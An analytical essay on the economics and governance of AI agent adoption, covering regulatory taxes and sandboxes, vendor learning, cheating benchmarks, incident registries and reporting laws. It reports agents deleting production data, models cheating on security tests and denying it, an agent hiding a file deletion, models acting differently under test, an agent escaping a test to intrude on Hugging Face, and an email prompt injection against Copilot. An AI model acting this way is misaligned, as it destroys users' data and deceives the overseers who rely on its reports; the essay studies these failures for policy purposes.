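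When learning happens in the lab and adoption is irreversible, adoption can start sooner if the potential damage is smaller, because the planner was delaying to avoid getting stuck with a harmful technology.

One modest safeguard is to require a person's approval before an agent does something hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi tested such a rule on 2,158 recorded runs. It would have required approval before the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular action. A simpler rule, based only on whether the agent was reading or writing, would have done so in 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, the first rule would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule.

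The extra 11 attacks all depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The runs also used only one fairly old model, and nobody was there to approve or refuse requests. A person asked for approval that often might soon stop reading them.

### What laboratory tests can and can't reveal

Gans argues that laboratory tests work best when a product behaves in the test much as it will in use, and cites drugs and building codes as areas that already rely on such tests. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. For instance, a test may show that an AI tutor gives correct answers, but not whether pupils will stop trying once they all have one.

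Agents fall somewhere in between. Researchers can run the same agent many times and change one detail at a time, which they could never do with a real firm. That was how they learned that Mythos 5 still attacked after being told its target was a real person. A deployer could hardly have found that out by watching its own agent.

Other failures are much harder to reproduce. The PocketOS deletion depended on choices by four companies, and no tester would have thought to combine those choices without already suspecting the problem. Tests also can't easily show what happens after six months without incident, when the employee who is supposed to check the agent's work has stopped doing so. Some models also behave better when they detect signs of a test.

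Laboratory tests can also cause harm. In AISI's original test of Mythos 5, an attack reached a real maintainer, and without that attack the researchers would not have known what to replay. Learning in the laboratory and learning through use are therefore less separate than they are in the models. Use reveals failures that nobody imagined, and laboratories can then work out their causes if someone passes on the details.

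### What each model would have a government do

Acemoglu and Lensman's preferred remedy is a tax on using the technology, equal to the expected damage that the firm doesn't bear. If f is the part of h that the firm bears, the tax is

μλη(h − f)N/(ρ − g_N).

It should be higher in industries that would find it hard to switch back or that do more harm to outsiders. It falls as people grow more confident and rises as the technology becomes more powerful. It eventually disappears only if people learn about the danger faster than the technology improves (λ > g_N). Making firms liable for harm to others would serve a similar purpose, if victims can find the firm and the firm can pay.

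A government would struggle to calculate a separate tax for each industry. A single tax is easier, but it can't change the order in which industries adopt. If a social media platform bears less of the damage than a hospital, it will still adopt first, even if it harms society more.

For that problem, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting less dangerous industries adopt the technology freely and barring the others until a set date. For agents, that might mean letting them order office supplies now but change prescriptions only later. They call this a regulatory sandbox, though regulators usually use the term for supervised testing, as in the EU's AI Act. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first sandbox of this supervised kind in 2016, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025).

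In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) use "sandbox" in a sense closer to the regulators'. They argue that taxes on expected harm are not enough when developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each one believes, because a wrongly confident developer will release a dangerous system anyway. They propose that the regulator first decide whether a system can go straight to the public or must go through a sandbox experiment, then use the results of any experiment to approve the system or withdraw it.

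Gans's model supports quick adoption when a firm can stop using an agent and the harm appears only in use. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model supports expanding in steps, with each step depending on evidence from the last. The two approaches are reasonably compatible for agents. A regulator could allow low-risk, easily stopped uses immediately and limit how quickly firms extend agents to payments, medical records and other areas where mistakes are hard to undo.

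All of these policies depend on information that firms hold, because a regulator can't set a sensible tax, end a ban or raise a cap without knowing what has gone wrong so far and how much agents were used in that time. The simplest way to get that information is to require firms to provide it before they expand. A vendor that wants its refund agent in 5,000 shops would first have to submit the accident reports from the first 1,000, along with the number of refunds the agent handled. If the vendor filed no report for a quarter, the cap would stay where it was.

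## What vendors learn from their customers' failures

Vendors can learn from their first customers even if no regulator requires accident reports. Software often sends its maker a running record of what it does, called telemetry, which lets a vendor compare thousands of unconnected firms. But telemetry seldom shows which of an agent's actions someone later regretted.

### From one customer's log to everyone's software

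Suppose the dental-software firm's agent can't log in to a test system, finds a stray key and deletes the clinics' bookings with it, much as happened at PocketOS. Four companies hold part of the evidence:

| Company | What it can see | What it probably can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The agent's session, the database log and the clinics' complaints | Whether the same thing has happened elsewhere |
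| Cloud host | A delete command with a valid key | That nobody wanted the deletion |
| Agent product maker | The session, if the customer's settings allow it, and similar sessions at other firms | How much the deletion cost |
| Model developer | Separate requests from the product, and the model's replies | What the product did with each reply |

The model's developer often has the least information about a customer's failures. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company cannot reliably link separate requests from a customer's product into one session. It can follow whole sessions only in its own products, such as its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic is therefore more likely to notice a recurring failure in Claude Code than in a customer's product such as Cursor, even if the same model causes it in both.

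Contracts restrict what vendors can do with their customers' data. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on data that businesses send through its programming interface unless they opt in, and Anthropic's commercial terms have also long prohibited such training. Some customers arrange for the developer to keep no copy of their requests. A firm that handles patients' appointments has good reason to want this.

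Under these terms, a vendor can still fix a failure that a customer reports. If the dental firm sends in a log, an engineer can read it and change a default setting without training a model on it. The terms mainly make it harder to find failures that nobody reports. If the firm restores a backup without reporting the failure, the product maker may have only a record of a session that seems to have ended normally.

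Vendors can learn about some failures from public complaints. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaving agents from places such as GitHub, where many vendors take bug reports.

Once a vendor understands the failure, the fix can go in the product or in the model. If the product maker requires approval before any deletion, every customer gets the protection with the next update, and the requirement works however the model behaves. Retraining the model takes longer and only makes the mistake less likely. Replit's separate databases and Railway's delay on deletions were both fixes outside the model.

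Vendors can also learn the wrong lesson from user feedback. After OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable model in 2025, it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had given users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a new role in training. People in a small trial liked the model, and OpenAI released it although some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. Ratings could mislead agent vendors in the same way, because a user may well give an agent a thumbs-up before noticing that it has deleted their backups.

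### Why later customers get the fix for free

If the dental firm loses $50,000, and 10,000 other customers each have a 0.1% chance a year of the same accident, a new default that prevents it saves those customers an average of $500,000 a year in total (10,000 × 0.001 × $50,000). A firm that signs up next month gets the new default for the ordinary subscription price and may never learn why it exists.

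The vendor would find it hard to charge extra for the fix, because it would have to advertise that its product used to delete databases, and rivals could copy the new default within weeks. Charging only the later customers and passing the money to the dental firm would be even harder.

In return, the dental firm may get a refund, as Replit promised SaaStr, or may already have had an early customer's discount. It also gets the fixes prompted by other customers' accidents for as long as it stays with the vendor. Customers contribute unequally to those fixes, though, because the firms that give agents the most authority will tend to have the worst accidents, while a firm whose agent only drafts changes contributes little and receives the same updates.

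Software companies commonly pay outsiders who report security flaws. A full log of an accident provides similar information, so a vendor could pay customers for such logs too. In the example, $5,000 for a usable log would be cheap compared with $500,000 a year of avoided losses, and too small to make a customer careless with a $50,000 database.

### What vendors publish about use

Anthropic's study is among the most detailed accounts a vendor has published of how customers use agents. It drew on millions of interactions, including a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as editing a file or sending a message. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. In the sample, 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

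Anthropic's model Claude classified the data, which privacy rules kept the researchers from reading themselves. Checks against internal data showed that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether a customer's agent executed a financial trade or only simulated one.

The study leaves out activities that only a few customers engage in. This protects those customers' privacy, but it also excludes some of the earliest deployers, whose unusual uses are the ones people have the least experience with.

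Claude Code users gave the agent more freedom as they got used to it. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed, and argues against rules requiring approval for each one. Users can interrupt a mistake that unfolds over ten minutes, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which left little time to step in.

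In a later report, Anthropic used about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to study whether people without coding experience can direct an agent through complex work. This kind of research provides data outsiders lack on how much agents are used, which they need to work out an accident rate. But the autonomy study doesn't report the number of accidents, so readers can't calculate how often Anthropic's agents do harm.

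### Releasing models in stages

AI laboratories have long argued that releasing models step by step lets everyone learn from their use. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained that the pauses gave people time to study the risks of each version before the next came out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition would give the public and institutions time to adapt, and that developers can't foresee every problem in the laboratory.

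The PocketOS accident supports the last point. But the argument holds only if pauses are long enough for failures to appear, and competition shortens the pauses. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, contrasted Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model with the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to set off among rivals.

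Another objection concerns the people exposed to a technology while society learns how it fails. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argued in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) that introducing an untried technology into society is a kind of experiment, and should meet conditions such as consent, monitoring and the ability to stop. A deployer arguably consents when it signs up, but the clinics' patients don't.

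Former staff have also disputed how OpenAI applies the idea. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) attributed the caution over GPT-2 to an older view that powerful AI would arrive in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, replied that it had been an early case of step-by-step deployment, and warned against demanding overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before taking precautions.

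A developer can also choose its first users. Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown security flaws by itself. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic restricted access when it unveiled the model in April 2026, so that defenders could repair their systems before a wider release. Those first users could fix the flaws they found, whereas the first users of an ordinary agent are whoever signs up. In both cases the developer decides when to move to the next stage, and it earns more by moving sooner. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit would give that decision to a regulator.

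### Whether harm per use is falling

If vendors are learning, agents should do less harm per task over time. AIUC, the agent insurance and certification company, tried to measure something close to this for advanced AI in general by comparing an index of incidents with an index of use from 2023 to 2025. It hoped to produce an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven.

Incidents grew by roughly 100% a year, which means they doubled, and use grew by roughly 350% a year, which means it multiplied by 4.5. After two years the ratio of incidents to use is

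(2 / 4.5)² ≈ 0.20

of its starting value, a fall of 80%. Over the same two years, incidents multiply by 2² = 4 and use by 4.5² ≈ 20. The index's exact values are 3.77 and 19.26, which give a ratio of 19.6%. So each use became much less likely to produce an incident, while the world had nearly four times as many incidents to deal with.

The incident index is the average of four series, each meant to be measured against its own 2023 value:

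| Series | What it counts | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Publicly reported incidents with generative AI | Media attention raises the count and growing underreporting lowers it |
| OpenAI's disclosures | Notices and removals under the EU's Digital Services Act, and reports of child exploitation | Better detection produces more reports, some of them about harm that OpenAI prevented |
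| Anthropic's disclosures | Banned accounts and reports of child exploitation | The same, and there is no usable figure for 2023 |
| Lawsuits | 173 suits involving generative AI filed from 2023 to 2025 | Filings depend on lawyers as well as harm, and most are American |

The use index averages the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on model access. Business spending counts twice to balance the consumer figures.

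AIUC tested the result by removing one or two series at a time. The ratio fell from 2023 to 2025 in 44 of the 45 versions, and with one series removed, its 2025 value was between 11.2% and 30.9% of its 2023 value. In the version where it did not fall, only the two companies' disclosures remained in the incident index, which rose to 145.8 times its starting value because so much of the 2023 data was missing.

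These tests show that the fall doesn't depend on any single series, but they can't show that the series measure the right thing. Much of the incident index concerns people misusing chatbots, not agents making mistakes. The only comparison within one company also shows a much smaller fall. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the number of actions and reports per message fell by only 12.5%. More effort at detection may partly explain why the fall was so small.

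Underreporting alone probably doesn't explain the 80% fall. If the share of incidents that became visible had halved since 2023, the true ratio would still have fallen to about 39% of its starting value. The share would have to have dropped to a fifth of its 2023 level for there to have been no improvement.

A change in what people use AI for is harder to rule out. Suppose chatbots cause one incident per million uses and agents cause ten. In the first year, people use each 10 million times, and there are 110 incidents, or 5.5 per million uses. Two years later, there are 350 million chatbot uses and 50 million agent tasks, with 850 incidents, or about 2.1 per million. The combined rate has fallen by 61% although neither technology has become safer, and agents now cause 500 incidents instead of 100. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that consumer figures dominate the use index, while they are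 concerned with businesses and agents, and they call the result directional rather than definitive.

The ratio also gives a $600 mistake and a death equal weight. Trout and colleagues argue that the worst losses are growing. They contrast Air Canada's fare dispute with a suit against Google by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that says false statements in AI search results cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. They also point to wrongful-death suits that could each settle for millions. These are examples rather than measurements, and with four times as many incidents, the largest loss would tend to be larger by chance alone. But if incidents quadruple and the average loss doubles, total losses rise eightfold, even if the ratio falls by 80%.

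### Whether newer agents are more reliable

Tests of agents avoid some of these problems, because researchers can give each model the same tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison across model generations. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026. The agents did 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, five times each. The researchers also reworded instructions, deliberately made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were.

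One of their measures captures whether an agent that gets a task right will get it right again. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the consistency score for that task is

(2p − 1)².

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 for consistency, because a deployer knows what to expect from it. An agent that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36. Scores were low even for the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Seeing an agent handle one refund correctly therefore tells a deployer little about whether it will handle the next one correctly.

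Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any in research. The researchers scored safety separately so that an average couldn't hide rare disasters, and safety improved more. Recent models committed violations, such as changing a booking without authority, much less often, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind. The tests used one software set-up for each kind of task and an AI judge to spot violations, so a deployer's own agent may behave differently.

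Rates of cheating also depend on the vendor and the test. In July 2026, AISI reported how often models took forbidden or out-of-scope actions to pass its cyber-security tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, three successive OpenAI models did so in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of runs, which suggests little progress between them. Two Anthropic models did so in 9.1% and 7.8%. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) noted that the models often failed to admit it when questioned afterwards.

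Newer models do much better on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety-testing company launched in December 2026. It measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. In one, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives results that are missing from the tracker's front page:

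| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The drop from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5 is the clearest sign of progress within one vendor, though the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. OpenAI's 0.8% can't be compared with AISI's 12.6% for an older model because the tests differ. Gray Swan says it funds the public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to developers.

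The best and worst models differ so much that a deployer's choice of vendor may matter more than waiting a few months for the next version. None of these tests shows where the improvement came from, because the scores would look the same whether a developer learned from customers' accidents, from its own tests or from watching a rival.

### How quickly lessons go out of date

Gray Swan's five newest reports, all dated between 10 and 18 November 2026, cover models from two developers. By then, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each replaced the newest of its models included in the Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues, which appeared at a conference that same year.

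A new model can be better on average and still fail in new ways. Rabanser and colleagues found that some of the latest models had become worse on research tasks at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones. A deployer that had learned to trust its agent's stated confidence would have to check again whether that confidence was reliable. A firm that switches to a new model is therefore partly an early deployer again, even if it has used agents for years.

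A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Let customers do n tasks with each generation of a model, and let a share c of past experience still apply after each change. The useful experience then builds up to at most

n + cn + c²n + … = n / (1 − c).

If customers run a million tasks per generation and half of the experience carries over to the next, the total experience never exceeds two million tasks. By the rule of thumb that insurers can use, ruling out a failure that happens once in a million tasks takes about three million clean runs. Customers would never reach that number with half carrying over, but they eventually would with 70%.

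Much greater use would also solve the problem, and this gives vendors with many customers an advantage. A firm that does 20,000 tasks a year would need 150 years to reach three million alone. Its vendor might reach that number in days, but the extra tasks help only if the vendor can tell which ones went wrong. That depends on reports and logs that customers may not share.

Backups stay useful whichever model an agent runs on, but lessons about how to word its instructions are much less durable, because wording that prevented failures with one model may not work with its successor.

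A vendor can turn a customer's failure into a test. The maker of the dental firm's agent could recreate the situation, with a failed login and a stray key, and run every new model through it before release. If the vendor published the test, rivals and later adopters could run it too. But developers might then train their models on it, and a model could pass the test but still use keys it happens to find elsewhere. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, so the public can see the scores but not the tests.

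## What the public record of agent failures contains

Outsiders can use test scores to compare how agents behave in invented situations, but they depend on published accounts to learn how agents fail in real ones. People's reasons for publishing these accounts determine which failures the public hears about.

### How a failure becomes public

| Route | Example | What tends to get through | What tends not to |
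|---|---|---|---|
| A victim's post | Crane on PocketOS | Sudden, dramatic losses at firms with an audience | Embarrassing mistakes, and losses nobody noticed |
| The press | The gym waitlist | Firsts, oddities and famous names | The tenth deletion of the same kind |
| A researcher's disclosure | EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot | Weaknesses that an attacker could exploit | Accidents without an attacker |
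| A lawsuit | Moffatt against Air Canada | Losses the law recognises, with somebody to sue | Small or untraceable losses |
| A company's own report | OpenAI and Anthropic on agents that got out of tests | Failures the company looked for, or that a victim had already noticed | Failures the company can keep quiet |
| A legal duty to report | A death caused by a medical AI system | Deaths, injuries and other severe harm | Near misses and most financial losses |

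Two of these routes produced quite different accounts of the intrusion at Hugging Face. In its notice of 16 July 2026, Hugging Face described an intruder, apparently an autonomous agent, that had taken internal credentials and spent several days exploring its systems. *The Courtesy Regime*, on the blog harmoniousdiscourse, points out that Hugging Face could not name the model involved. OpenAI, which had run the test that led to the intrusion and was the only party able to explain the cause, named the model five days after the notice, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

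OpenAI's announcement also led to Anthropic's. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models Gone Rogue* recounts that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 of its own records within days. A company that never searches its records has nothing to disclose, so it may look safer than one that searches them. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, concluded that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for compulsory ones.

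Three databases collect much of what becomes public about AI failures in general. Editors at the AI Incident Database group news reports by event, accept submissions from anyone and include near misses. AIAAIC also covers controversies. The OECD's monitor gathers news articles automatically and separates incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which could have caused harm. All three depend heavily on the press, and none consistently records what an agent was allowed to do or what stopped it.

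### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to fill that gap. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including the existing databases, security advisories, court records, academic papers and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Each record needs a working source and a quotation that supports it. The researchers left out another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a source for them.

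For each record, one person judged how the event came to light and whether a real party suffered a consequence. If a researcher showed that an attack would work on a product but nobody was hurt, the harm counted as demonstrated, not realised.

| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| An actual attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| A failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
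| Responsible disclosure of a flaw, usually to the vendor first | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Security researchers look for flaws before anyone exploits them, so their disclosures rarely involve a victim. Accidents like the one at PocketOS usually become public because they harmed someone. An accidental near miss tends to go unreported, because nobody has a loss to complain about or a discovery to announce. The figure of 87 out of 92 therefore doesn't mean that 95% of accidental failures do damage.

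Some of the 92 accidents have little to do with the agents that firms are now adopting. Comparing the registry's totals shows that 44 involve robots or other physical machines that don't run on generative AI. In ten others, the agent did not itself act, for example because a person acted on a system's bad advice. That leaves only 38 cases from four years of public reports in which a generative AI agent did something harmful or dangerous without an attacker, as happened at SaaStr and PocketOS. Of these, 34 involved realised harm.

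A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the check doesn't show whether two people working independently would agree. A supporting quotation proves only that somebody made a claim, which may be false. The researchers searched in English. They disclose as a conflict of interest that their employer sells security products for agents.

### Why the registry can't give a failure rate

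The number of failures that reach the public is

U × r × v

where U is how many tasks agents do, r is the number of failures per task and v is the share of failures that become public. The registry supplies the result of this multiplication but none of the three numbers in it.

Suppose two coding agents each have five deletions on the public record. The first has done one million tasks, and half of its deletions became public, so it made ten, or one per 100,000 tasks. The second has done ten million tasks, but only 1% of its deletions became public, so it made 500, or one per 20,000 tasks. The second agent makes deletions five times as often per task, although the public counts are the same.

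The share of records with realised harm is no better as a measure of danger. It is 38% for the whole registry, but if researchers published 100 more harmless demonstrations, it would fall to 31% without any agent becoming safer. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, the share is 24%. It would be 31% without the 75 records from one independent research site, none of which involved realised harm.

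Autonomy may well be dangerous, but for the same reason we can't tell that from those 336 records. Harm was realised in 8% of the records involving agents that needed approval and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. But more than half of the records on fully autonomous agents came from real attacks and accidents, compared with two of the 25 on agents that needed approval. When Kumar and colleagues used the whole registry and gave every level of autonomy the same mix of routes, the shares were 41% and 45%.

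The records are least complete on the facts that insurers and deployers most need. Data on financial losses and on whether the damage could be undone were too sparse to analyse. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information on whether a safeguard worked. News reports seldom cover successful safeguards, so a deployer can't use the registry to find out which ones are worth buying.

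The registry is more useful for finding what safety tests leave out. InjecAgent, a widely known test of agents, has 1,054 cases, and in every one an attacker has hidden an instruction in something the agent reads. An agent could pass them all and still delete a database without any attack. One real accident is enough to show that a test is missing, even if nobody knows how often such accidents happen.

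### What companies tell their investors

Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe their important risks in regular filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They can be liable for misleading investors, so a filing should be more reliable than a press release.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) examined whether these filings had warned of the harms AI later caused. Their paper, *Whose Risks Count?*, starts with 9,001 incidents from the three databases, going back to 2016. The incidents involve all kinds of AI, including driver assistance and social media algorithms as well as agents. Only 2,230 involved a company registered with the SEC, and 1,901 of these had filings from both before and after the incident. Language models sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk, and human checks on samples agreed closely with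 the results.

An incident counted as "missed" if the company had warned of that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing.

| Finding | Number | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Missed incidents of any kind | 950 (50%) | 1,901 matched incidents |
| Missed system failures | 263 (33%) | 796 system failures |
| Missed social system harms | 165 (98%) | 169 social system harms |
| Incidents the company itself reported | 33 (1.7%) | 1,901 matched incidents |

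The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, which are errors, breakdowns and security weaknesses. They did so for 2% of social system harms, which include disinformation, mass surveillance and damage to the news media. In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search results cut visits to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about the type of harm in the first case but not the second.

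The most likely explanation is the legal test for disclosure, under which a risk belongs in the filing if a reasonable investor would consider it important. In the notation of the dental-software example, investors care about the firm's own loss, F, and the part of other people's losses that the firm ends up bearing, sT. The rest of T may never appear in the filing. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because Allmendinger and colleagues could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them.

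Other firms can learn little even from the covered incidents. A general warning that the company's AI might make mistakes could be enough for an incident to count as covered. In 845 cases, the company's warnings covered the type of risk both before and after the incident. Companies left the warning unchanged in 378 of these cases and made only vague changes in another 368. Only 23 incidents led to a revision that mentioned the technology, product or harm involved.

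Companies have been adding warnings, and the share of missed incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The drop may reflect boilerplate rather than greater candour. After the SEC issued cybersecurity guidance in 2011, companies began warning of cyberattacks whether or not they were particularly exposed, and the warnings became less useful for predicting breaches.

Deployers disclose less than vendors. Companies had already warned of the type of risk in 58% of incidents where they supplied the AI system, but in 24% of those where they only used one. Some deployers may believe a general warning about faulty products also covers AI. Privately held firms such as PocketOS don't file disclosures, and the study also leaves out OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

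Mandatory disclosure can improve safety when it is specific. Injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Most AI warnings describe only what might happen, unlike those records, which listed past events at each mine.

### What a report needs in order to teach anything

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information the agent had at the time. Cognitive errors are mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

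All three may have contributed at PocketOS. The stray token was a contextual factor, and choosing to delete a volume to fix a login problem was an error in deciding. Something in the model's training or in Cursor's software presumably made that choice more likely, but nobody outside those companies can say what. Investigators would need three kinds of information to find out:

| Information | What it includes | What it could settle at PocketOS |
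|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, everything the agent read, its written reasoning, and each action with its time | Whether the agent overlooked Crane's rules or considered them and went ahead |
| System documentation | The exact model version, the settings and recent changes | Which approvals were switched on, and whether an update had affected them |
| Tool information | What each tool and key allowed, and the state of the tool before and after | Whether a token for web domains could delete live data |

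Outsiders can answer the last question because Crane, Railway and independent programmers all wrote about the tokens. People still argue about Cursor's responsibility partly because the public doesn't have answers to the other two questions.

EchoLeak shows how a missing log can leave people unsure what to fix. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft corrected the flaw after they reported it. Microsoft's public notice doesn't contain enough information to tell whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a request from its user or recognised it as suspicious and obeyed anyway. The first problem calls for a better way of marking where text comes from, and the second for a model that refuses.

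Logs often contain private data, so Ezell and colleagues recommend two levels of detail. The incident report would include edited logs, the exact model version and a description of the tools. Developers and deployers would keep the full records and show them to investigators on request. This works only if they keep the records long enough. In 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' data for 30 days by default. The EU's AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. Even six months may be too short, since Anthropic did not find its January 2026 intrusion until August.

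A log of an agent's actions may also omit who authorized them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report on a compromised agent should contain. It recommends adding a record of every change to the agent's memory, whose permissions the agent was using at each step, and how much autonomy it had in practice as well as how much its designers intended. The two can differ if, for example, a human who is supposed to review the agent's actions clicks "approve" without reading them.

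Official forms collect much less information than this, and they differ. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared three in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The European Commission's draft form covers what went wrong and the likely cause, leaving the details for a later report. The OECD's form collects more information about how people were using the system, and the form from CSET, an American research centre, collects more technical documents. Sidhu and colleagues attribute the differences to a more basic disagreement about whether a report should explain an accident or only alert investigators to it.

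In a study of cloud services for generative AI, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A reporting system that collected only what vendors' software detects would miss many failures, so customers need a way to report too.

### Who has to report, and what the public sees

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws that require some AI companies to report serious failures:

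| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities or the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No individual reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" | No individual reports |
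| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | An annual report by the new office |

All four duties fall mainly on vendors. In the AI Act, a "provider" is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. A "serious incident" is one that involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

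The EU's amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the new text. Article 73, on incident reporting, has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Until then, it is doubtful whether Article 73 requires anyone to report anything. Deployers don't have to tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents until the same later dates.

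The amendments also changed who receives some reports. A company that makes both the general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it will usually report to the AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority. If different companies make the model and the system, the system's provider reports to the authority in the country where the incident happened.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it for the past four months. A voluntary code of practice gives developers between two and 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm. OpenAI told both the AI Office and the public about the Hugging Face intrusion. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones.

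The Act may not apply, partly because it exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) notes that its effect is unclear when a model escapes from a test and affects real systems. One of the two OpenAI models was already publicly available, which weakens the case for an exemption, but the next escape may involve only unreleased models.

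SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of "critical safety incident" it covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
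- a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk

The last item is unusual because it doesn't require harm. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so it probably falls outside the first three and may well fall outside the fourth. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* mentions assessments that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events.

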